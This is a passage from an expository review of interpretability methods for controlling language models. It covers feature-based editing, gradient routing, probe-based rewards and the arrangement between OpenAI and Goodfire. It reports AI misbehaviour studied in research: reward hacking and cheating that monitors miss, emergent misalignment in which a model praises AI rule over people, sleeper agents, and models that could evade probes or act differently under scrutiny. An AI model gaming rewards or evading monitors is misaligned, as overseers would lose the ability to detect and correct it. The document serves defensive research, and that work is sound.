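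Edits also worked better when the selected features described the topic well. In Gemma, the closer the match, the less the model could still answer about the topic (a correlation of −0.72). PISCES worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which didn't. This is better evidence than the ROME results that understanding a network helps control it, though it covers only 11 topics. The main comparison was also with other erasure methods rather than with the same kind of edit at other neurons, so it doesn't resolve Wang and Veitch's question. Still, the results suggest that knowing what a part adds to the model's computation is a better guide to editing than knowing where information is present.

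### Parts that compensate

One reason for the gap is that later parts of a network can undo a change before it reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, when they did this to attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's top answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less.

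At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer adds 10 to an answer's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3. The layer would look much less important than it is, and someone trying to suppress the answer would get less than a third of the intended effect. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training, which earlier researchers had blamed for such responses.

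Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts aren't reacting to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons gradually. A strength λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded measurably, and their contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

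contribution = a + γλ

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is −2. The part contributes −1.5 normally, 0.5 when λ is 0, and 2.5 when λ is −1. The part was already pushing against the signal, so its contribution rises when the signal is removed. A researcher who compares only the first two values may think the part switched on to repair the damage. Of the 68 parts, 52 pushed against the signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers had selected parts that write words related to truth and falsehood.

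If this holds more widely, researchers could plan for compensation. For example, if later parts of the network always restored 70% of a change, a researcher who wanted to lower a score by 10 would need to remove about 33. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, and the size of γ could be partly predicted from the weights alone. But the response was linear only within the normal range of activations and levelled off beyond it. The larger change needed to offset compensation might fall outside this range, and stronger steering also tends to cause more side effects.

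### Pathways that a model does not normally use

An intervention can also work through a route that played no part in the original behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the signal.

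Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to act as if it were 5. Copying h₃ from a run with input 5 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. The researcher could instead patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units. The reading along v is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Adding the difference along v gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also works, because it uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

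Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something away, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient. They used gradient descent to find a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a similar test on a residual-stream direction supported by other evidence, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

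The same mechanism may explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembles an intervention along one such direction. ROME could therefore create a route for the new fact in a layer that never stored the old one. They don't count this as a fault in the edit, since editing is supposed to alter the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

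The unused route may still be a less dependable way to control the network. If h₁ stays at 1 on some new inputs while h₃ goes from 1 to 5, the patch along v leaves the output at 1, but the patch on h₃ still changes it to 5.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the patching method, which several of them had developed. They argue that these findings reflect how networks represent things and are not illusions. Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction may lose some of its effect when researchers remove the ignored part. For example, they remove that part from h₃ in the small network, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remaining direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

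This small network can't settle the dispute, because h₃ and the misleading direction v both pass Makelov and colleagues' test. They rescale each direction to a length of one before patching, and with that step the output is 5, so h₃ passes. The direction v passes because the network has only one output.

Wu and colleagues' better objection to the experiment with names is that patching along the misleading direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model usually share such a signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half matters. In their separate experiments on facts, patching did change the model's answers, and the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores. The phenomenon therefore seems real, though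 how often it occurs is still uncertain.

### Several explanations for one network

The small network also has more than one accurate description. If we rotate the axes used to describe its hidden units, v can take over the role of h₃. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. They see nothing wrong with a network having several correct descriptions. Makelov and colleagues think one description is usually preferable in a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

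Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks have this problem. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests. Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, so it is unclear how far the result carries over, but sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds raise a similar problem.

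Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is prediction or control. For example, a developer who wants truthful answers can use any of Wang and Veitch's five attention heads without knowing which one the model "really" uses. Having more than one explanation becomes a problem when two of them fit every test so far but give different predictions for a new case, as the explanations based on h₃ and v do once h₁ stops following the input. Researchers can tell them apart only by finding an input or an intervention for which the predictions differ, and tests on familiar prompts may never include one.

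## Controlling what a model learns during training

An edit to a trained network has to work even on prompts nobody has tried. It may be easier to influence what the network learns during training, an approach Goodfire calls intentional design. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and the lead author of the Hydra effect study, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026.

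McGrath likens ordinary training to an open-loop system, which runs without checking its results. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, while a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts. Gradient descent does respond to the loss, but the loss doesn't show what the model learned in order to lower it. Developers find that out afterwards by testing the model, then change the data or the objective and train again, so they can fix only the faults their tests catch. McGrath wants interpretability tools to show what the model is about to learn from each example, so that developers can accept or reject it.

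Nobody would write the network's rules by hand, so McGrath thinks the plan is consistent with Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which make good use of computation work best in the end. The plan also gives interpretability a practical test, because training either produces the intended result or doesn't.

### Splitting a gradient into features

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time, which the developer may not want.

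To see the two lessons separately, Goodfire splits the gradient with a sparse autoencoder. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at one token, d a feature's direction, and z the feature's strength at that token. The feature's part of the gradient is

c = average over tokens of z(d·g)

Here d·g is the rate at which the loss changes as the stream moves along d. When d·g is negative, more of the feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen the feature. Suppose a text has two tokens, on which the pirate feature has strengths 4 and 2 and d·g is −0.5 and −0.2, respectively. Then c = (−2 − 0.4)/2 = −1.2. If c is −0.8 for the addition feature, training on this text tends to strengthen the pirate feature more than the addition feature.

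The feature labels make it possible to connect this list with a request in ordinary language, such as "stop talking like a pirate". They can also reveal unintended lessons. In Goodfire's example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

McGrath calls the calculation "somewhat hacky", and it has gaps. It multiplies by z, so a feature absent from the text always gets zero, even if training on the text would make the model start using it. It also considers only the activations on one text, while training changes weights that affect every text. Finally, it depends on the labels, which may describe when a feature is active but not what it does, as Anthropic found with its "gender bias awareness" feature.

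### Why blocking a direction fails

The simplest way to keep the model from learning the pirate style would be to delete the pirate direction from the gradient before updating the weights. McGrath reports that this fails because the model learns the style in another way.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose both weights start at 0, the strength of the pirate style is a + b, and the training text is most likely when a + b = 1. Let the loss be ½(1 − a − b)². The slope is the same for both weights, so training raises them equally until each is ½. If a researcher freezes b at 0, training raises a until it reaches 1, where the slope is zero. The table shows what happens if each step moves every free weight by a quarter of the remaining gap, 1 − a − b.

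| Step | a + b, both free | a + b, with b frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Freezing b slows the learning but doesn't stop it. A real model has far more than two weights that could produce the style, so blocking one direction may barely slow it. Any increase in pirate style still makes the text more likely, so training keeps pushing the model toward the style until the model has learned it or something else removes the reason to learn it. Goodfire's rule for its own methods is "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the algorithm that computes the gradient).

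### Taking a concept away while the model trains

Unwanted lessons can be much less obvious than pirate speech. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful advice and praise the idea of AI ruling over people when asked about things unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

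The training examples fit at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "act maliciously", and do not favour the narrower one. Goodfire cites the effect as evidence that it is hard to predict what a model will learn from a dataset.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to rule out the broader lesson. The researchers first look for directions related to the unwanted concept, using an SAE or a standard statistical method, and check what each one seems to represent. They then remove those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

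h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v is one unit long. After training, they stop removing them.

Unlike deleting part of the gradient, this method stops the concept from affecting the output during training, whichever weights produce it. In the small model, this means replacing a + b with 0. Changing a or b then makes no difference to the loss, so training changes neither weight, and the model has to fit the data in some other way. In open models with 24 and 32 billion parameters trained on the insecure-code data, the method cut misaligned answers by up to about a factor of ten. The models still learned the coding task about as well, with no change to the data.

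However, the method works only if the model can fit the data another way. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, but it can't predict pirate speech without representing pirate speech. If researchers removed the pirate direction, the loss would stay high, and the model would tend to relearn the style along another direction.

A developer could also deal with emergent misalignment by adding examples of harmless answers to general questions, but would have to guess which questions matter. Guessing which concept to ablate may be easier when the researcher can see which directions are active on the training examples.

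### Supplying a trait so that the model need not learn it

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Barez and colleagues report that a program can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. Personality changes during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector, so developers can watch for these changes during training.

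In preventative steering, researchers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. For example, they steer a model towards malice while it trains to keep it from becoming malicious. The small model helps explain why this makes sense. If the researcher supplies a fixed amount s, the strength of the style is a + b + s. With s = 1, the text is already as likely as it can be, so the slope is zero and a and b stay at 0. When the researcher removes s after training, the strength of the style falls to 0.

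The result depends on the size of the push, s. With s = 0.6, training raises a + b to 0.4, and that much of the style remains afterwards. With s = 1.4, training lowers a + b to −0.4, and the finished model avoids the style more than it did before. A real model may need a different push on each example, which a constant push can't provide.

Developers can get a similar effect without changing the activations. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt and remove it after training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried both steering and inoculation prompting on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, in a task that rewarded cheating. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on cheating and honest attempts. Both methods reduced cheating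 without eliminating it. Inoculation prompting doesn't use the model's internals, so this result gives little support to premise 4.

### Changing the data

Persona vectors can also help developers choose data. Before fine-tuning, developers can measure how far each example points along a vector, such as the one for malice, and inspect the examples that score highest. They then train the model as usual.

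The research institute Ai2, which makes the open Olmo models, describes a larger project of this sort that Goodfire carried out on Olmo 3. The project dealt with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Goodfire developed a method for predicting, before the full training run, which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen.

Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this to training pairs in which the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other didn't. The team then tested changes to the data meant to reverse this effect while keeping the improvements.

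The method also found that the training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. No one would have thought to include this behaviour in a test suite, but the method could detect it because it didn't need anyone to define the behaviour first.

Developers can also leave out a whole subject. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers filtered out text related to biological hazards before training. The models never acquired the knowledge, so it was hard to bring out by fine-tuning. In a follow-up, researchers used SAEs to help label individual tokens, and filtering those tokens did less harm to wanted abilities than dropping whole documents. Interpretability thus improved a method that acts only on data. In one experiment, however, filtering out some people's personal information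 made a model memorise more of the personal information that was left.

The main weakness of filtering is that it needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

### Sending lessons to parts that researchers can remove

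Gradient routing is designed to work better when labels are missing. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which weights each kind of example can update. All the weights still contribute to the output, but labelled examples update only a reserved part of the network, which the researchers delete after training.

In the small model, the labelled pirate texts change only b, so training raises b to 1 and leaves a at 0. Deleting b then removes the style. Freezing b failed because the style moved into a weight that the researchers kept. Routing avoids this by putting the style in a weight that they plan to delete.

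Routing can also deal with unlabelled texts. Suppose the labelled texts have raised b to 0.9, and training then reaches an unlabelled pirate text that can change both weights. The remaining gap is only 0.1, so training raises each weight by 0.05, and deleting b leaves a style of 0.05. With filtering, the labelled texts never enter training, so the unlabelled ones raise a + b to 1, and there is no special part to delete. Cloud and colleagues call routing's effect on unlabelled texts absorption. It requires both parts to be active at the same time, and it didn't occur when they tried a design in which one module handled labelled text and another handled everything else.

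They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to viruses, such as "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons made the model worse at predicting all text, so they had to repair it with a short round of fine-tuning. After that, and after retraining on two texts about hazardous biology, the model's loss on such texts was 0.182 higher than the original model's, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The increase on hazardous biology was almost as large when they left the 20 words out of the count, so deleting the neurons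 had affected more than the prediction of those words.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested it by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. Some of the other articles trained the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learned to work without it. The rest updated the whole network. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the resulting model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and earth science. It needed about 6% more computing power to learn general subjects equally well.

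They then fine-tuned each model on biology to see how much text it needed to return to the level of a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU (fine-tuning a finished model to forget) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology only | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

By this measure, routing removed knowledge of biology about as thoroughly as leaving biology out of the training data. The removal lasted far better than with ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. These models are tiny by current standards. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked out of the reserved part as the models grew. This trend is encouraging, but the tests covered a narrow range of sizes.

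*Beyond Data Filtering* requires training a model from scratch, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Hazardous text updates only a few designated experts, which developers can later remove. General text updates only the original experts while the designated ones are unavailable, and the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should then fade.

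### Routing in reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Rewards are hard to specify, so a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Lowering the reward when a monitor detects cheating penalizes only the cheating that the monitor catches, and no monitor catches everything. Ward and colleagues instead add two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the monitor flags keep their full reward but update only the set that will be deleted. The model therefore gets no more reward for cheating that the monitor misses than for cheating that it catches.

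Qwen3-8B was trained on arithmetic puzzles that it could either solve honestly or cheat on. A monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed the others.

| Training | Attempts that cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| No intervention | most |
| Lower reward for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Both sets of neurons, no routing, one set deleted | about 22% |
| Routing, one set deleted | almost none |

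The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, so a developer who relied on that monitor would have thought the model was honest. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never after it. On a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

In a larger test, Qwen3-32B learned from records of other models' coding work, some of which contained cheating. With routing, it never cheated, even with prompts designed to bring the behaviour out, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

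In the arithmetic experiment, Ward and colleagues also trained the neurons they meant to keep on a separate set of programming problems that offered no way to cheat. This helped, but developers won't always have such a set. When the researchers changed the arithmetic task so that only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing, and it needed no new neurons.

Gradient routing is good evidence that developers can control a model by acting on its parts. It is weaker evidence that they need to understand those parts, because researchers don't have to find or label any features. They assign a function to part of the network before training, then check that deleting that part has the intended effect. Gradient routing therefore depends very little on premise 1 of the argument for control.

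### Rewards from a probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's main published test of intentional design does depend on reading a model's internals. It targets hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Checking claims in long answers is resource-intensive, so in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for a signal that requires fewer resources.

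The researchers collected the model's answers to questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers used the results to train probes. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the pipeline prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes then estimate how good the retraction or correction is, and this score is part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

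The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a correction, the copy processes it, and the probes read the copy's activations. Because the copy never changes, training can raise the score only by changing the text of the corrections, not by changing how the model represents that text internally. The text could still mislead the probes, as it could any automatic judge, so the original model also grades whether each correction is clear and on topic. The three scores are multiplied, so a correction that does very badly on any of them gets little reward.

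The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that didn't come from the trained model alone:

| Source of the reduction | Share of hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10% |
| Corrections placed in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| The corrections themselves | 13% |

The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. The original model had a reduction of roughly 31% without any of this training when it was given the same monitoring and its corrections were placed in the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from reading the activations while the model runs, and a smaller part from changing what it learned.

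The side effects were small. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to provide the rewards would have cost about $344,000 over 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. When the team picked the best of 256 corrections, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own written grades. This suggests that Gemma's activations carried information about errors that the model couldn't express in those grades.

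Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could look like success. The team checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand. A comparison with a small text-only judge trained on the same labels would better show how much the internals contributed.

### Whether the signal stays reliable

The main objection to these methods, which Olah and his co-authors raised about feedback on process, is that training on an interpretability signal may make the signal unreliable. If a developer trains a model to lower its score on a deception probe, the model may still deceive while the probe no longer detects it. This is worse than an ordinary training failure because the developer also loses a way of noticing the problem. Amodei's plan to use interpretability like a medical scan depends on tools that training hasn't affected.

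Goodfire agrees that simple ways of training against a probe fail like this. McGrath proposes using some tools for training and keeping others for testing. This division is practical because a training tool has to run on every example and so must use little compute, while a test before release can take far longer. For example, SAEs might be used in training, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period might do the final check.

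How much this helps depends on how different the tools are. Suppose the training tool and the testing tool each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in ten does. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be. He also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical for now and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a leading model.

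The reply also draws on Goodfire's hallucination experiment, in which the reward probes reportedly selected corrections equally well whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The probe that detects false claims also kept working. On the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false claims. But training never used that probe as a reward, so its continued accuracy is weaker evidence against the objection. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, though they add that more training might change that. Hallucination may also be an easier test than deception, where a model might behave differently when it expects scrutiny.

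Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It announced intentional design along with $150 million of new investment, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with two of Goodfire's founders.

A probe's readings can also drift when nobody trains on them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers, which can teach a model to bluff. Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe to distinguish problems whose answer the model could derive (positive scores) from those whose answer it couldn't, and they applied the same probe afterward. In ten runs that had gone wrong, the average score was between +22 and +27 on problems with a derivable answer and between +2 and +13 on the others. The probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well, with a ranking score of 0.92 to 0.99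 out of 1. But because both averages were now positive, a developer who kept the original cutoff at zero would often have classified a problem as derivable when it wasn't. Developers therefore have to recalibrate a probe as the model changes.

Steven Byrnes defends training on internal signals under some conditions. He accepts the objection for the usual arrangement, in which training on a signal can reshape the representations that the signal reads. But he thinks human compassion works differently. People feel distress at the *belief* that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away, so something in the brain seems to produce a reward from the contents of a learned model of the world. Yet this distress doesn't make most people lose track of whether their friends are suffering. Byrnes's explanation is, roughly, that people update their beliefs based on how well those beliefs predict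 events, while the reward shapes what they want and do. On this view, an internal signal can stay reliable if the training it drives can't alter what it reads.

Goodfire's frozen copy is a simple way to meet that condition, but it can't represent anything the new model has learned since the copy was made. Today's language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and motives that learn from separate signals, so Byrnes's argument gives limited support to training them this way in general. Gradient routing avoids more of the problem because the monitor determines only which weights change and doesn't affect the reward.

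### The arrangement between OpenAI and Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine its models from within the company. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment".

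The findings are mostly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The four organisations can access model checkpoints, source code, training data and OpenAI's staff, depending on what they need. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

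Mowshowitz welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already spoken to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale.

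The arrangement shows that a leading developer finds interpretability useful enough to bring into its training work. It doesn't commit OpenAI to intentional design, because Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs while OpenAI's researchers decide what to change. Barez and colleagues describe a full system that would track some internal or behavioural measure during training, intervene when the measure crossed a preset limit, and then check that the problem didn't come back. Researchers have demonstrated these steps separately, but as of November 2026 nobody had published a system that performs all of them at scale.

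## Whether knowing all the features would be enough for control

The methods described so far used incomplete and unstable lists of features. Better tools may fix that, but even with a complete list of a model's features and a correct label for each, researchers would still lack several things that control requires.

### A chess program with every feature labelled

Imagine a neural network that plays chess better than any person and picks each move directly from the position. An analyst has a correct label for every feature in it, such as "my king is in the centre", "my bishop is pinned" and "few pieces are left", and can read or change any feature. But the analyst doesn't know how the features combine into a move.

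If the network lost a piece, this analyst could check whether the feature for the threat had been active. They could set up an alarm for any feature they chose. They could also turn features up and watch the results. Turning up "my king is under attack" would probably produce more defensive moves, but it wouldn't make the network better at noticing attacks and might make it defend against attacks that don't exist.

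The analyst couldn't work out the next move from the labels. Chess players usually keep the king near the edge of the board early on and bring it to the centre once few pieces are left. Suppose c is the strength of "my king is in the centre", e is 1 when few pieces are left and 0 otherwise, and the network's assessment of its own position includes the term

c(2e − 1)

This equals −c early in the game and +c near the end, so turning up the first feature lowers the assessment early and raises it late. Both labels are correct, but neither describes this rule. Carrying out a request such as "lose narrowly to this child without making it obvious" would depend on a great many such rules, and the analyst would have to return to trial and error.

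### How features interact

The missing rules are in the weights, which researchers can read, but there could be a huge number of them. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs, and some rules involve more than two features. Most pairs probably never interact. Circuit tracing is a way to find those that do, but it gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts.

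Even small networks can be hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third, just as two card shuffles done in a row amount to a single shuffle. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered both.

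Fixing a single fault may take much less than knowing all the features. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives an example in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Language models consistently say that someone who has had four drinks should drive the group home if everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this answer to one neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, reportedly with no side effects.

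The label "number of drinks" wouldn't have been enough for this repair, because the researcher also had to find out how the neuron affected the answer. Balsam nonetheless calls steering "cheating". It can prove that a mechanism matters, but the goal is a model in which the neuron is right to begin with. He compares a model to an old program whose modules are connected in the wrong places. He says researchers have become good at reading the program, but how to reorganise it remains unsolved.

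### Features that curve

The chess labels also assumed that each feature is one direction, so that a model can only have more or less of it. Days of the week don't fit this well. Suppose a model places them at equal distances around a circle, in a plane within its activation space:

```
         Wed
                   Tue
 Thu

            .           Mon

 Fri
                   Sun
         Sat
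```

Arranging the days of the week in a circle is efficient because "one day later" is always the same turn, about 51 degrees. If the seven days had unrelated directions, the model would need a separate rule for each day.

Someone who assumed that "one day later" was a direction would subtract Monday's position from Tuesday's. If the circle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (0, 0), this gives

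(0.62, 0.78) − (1, 0) = (−0.38, 0.78)

Adding this to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so the same addition moves Friday roughly a day back instead of a day forward.

Pushing the activations in a straight line from Monday to Friday causes a different problem. Halfway there, they are only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no day, so the later layers receive activations unlike any in training. Balsam thinks this explains why too little steering did nothing in Goodfire's old demo and too much produced gibberish. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire has found that steering along the curve works far better than steering in a straight line, and has used this method to control the number of blades in propeller-shaped proteins. Balsam also says that emotions lie on a wheel in practically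 every language model, arranged by how pleasant and intense they are, so the problem could affect attempts to adjust a chatbot's tone.

A better kind of list could largely close this gap. Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers are similar to SAEs but give each feature several numbers instead of one, and can find such shapes without labelled examples. Simple linear probes can still read the features. So the days of the week are an argument against treating every feature as a single direction, but not against the idea of features. Even so, a list of shapes doesn't explain how a model uses them. Balsam compares this with "the difference between understanding the periodic table and understanding chemistry".

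### Thousands of steps

A feature's strength describes one moment in a model's processing, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions to finish a task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. An intervention that rarely fails on single questions could therefore still fail on most long tasks.

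An agent's actions also take it into situations nobody tested, where a steering vector may stop working. Barez and colleagues point out that such failures produce no error message.

An agent's next action can depend partly on information stored outside its activations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train faults out of other models. Each attempt was a new session, and the agents relied on a memory file to know what they had already tried. Someone who knew all of such an agent's features would still have to read the file and predict how the agent would use it.

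Feedback makes the problem more manageable, because a monitor that checks every step can stop an agent before its errors add up. Long tasks also give the monitor more chances to notice a harmful plan. If signs of the plan appear at 20 steps and the monitor has an independent, even chance of noticing them at each one, it will miss all of them about once in a million tasks. But a monitor that misses a sign once will probably miss it again, so its misses are unlikely to be independent. The monitor will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of steps, it will raise about ten in a harmless task of 1,000 steps.

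### Goals

The chess network learned to win, but it need not have a feature that represents winning as a goal. The goal may exist only in how its features together affect its moves. It probably has a feature for being ahead, but turning that down would make it play as if it were behind, rather than play to lose. Someone who wanted it to play for a draw might find no feature to change, even with a complete list.

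Goals in language models could be spread out in the same way. Smith and colleagues suspected that "harmful intent" was when their SAE features detected it poorly. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 features most related to malice, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team could have missed features that have harmless descriptions but together contribute to deception.

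In many models, however, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers have also trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a certain trigger appears, and detected the hidden behaviour from their activations even though standard behavioural tests missed it. But refusing is a response to one request, and the sleeper agents' behaviour was planted on purpose. Neither result shows that it would be as easy to find a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training and that the model pursues over many steps.

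### Saying what is intended

To control a model as intended, people also need to be able to state what they intend. Barez and colleagues note that someone who understands the circuits behind refusal can audit and change them, but can't learn from them what the model should value.

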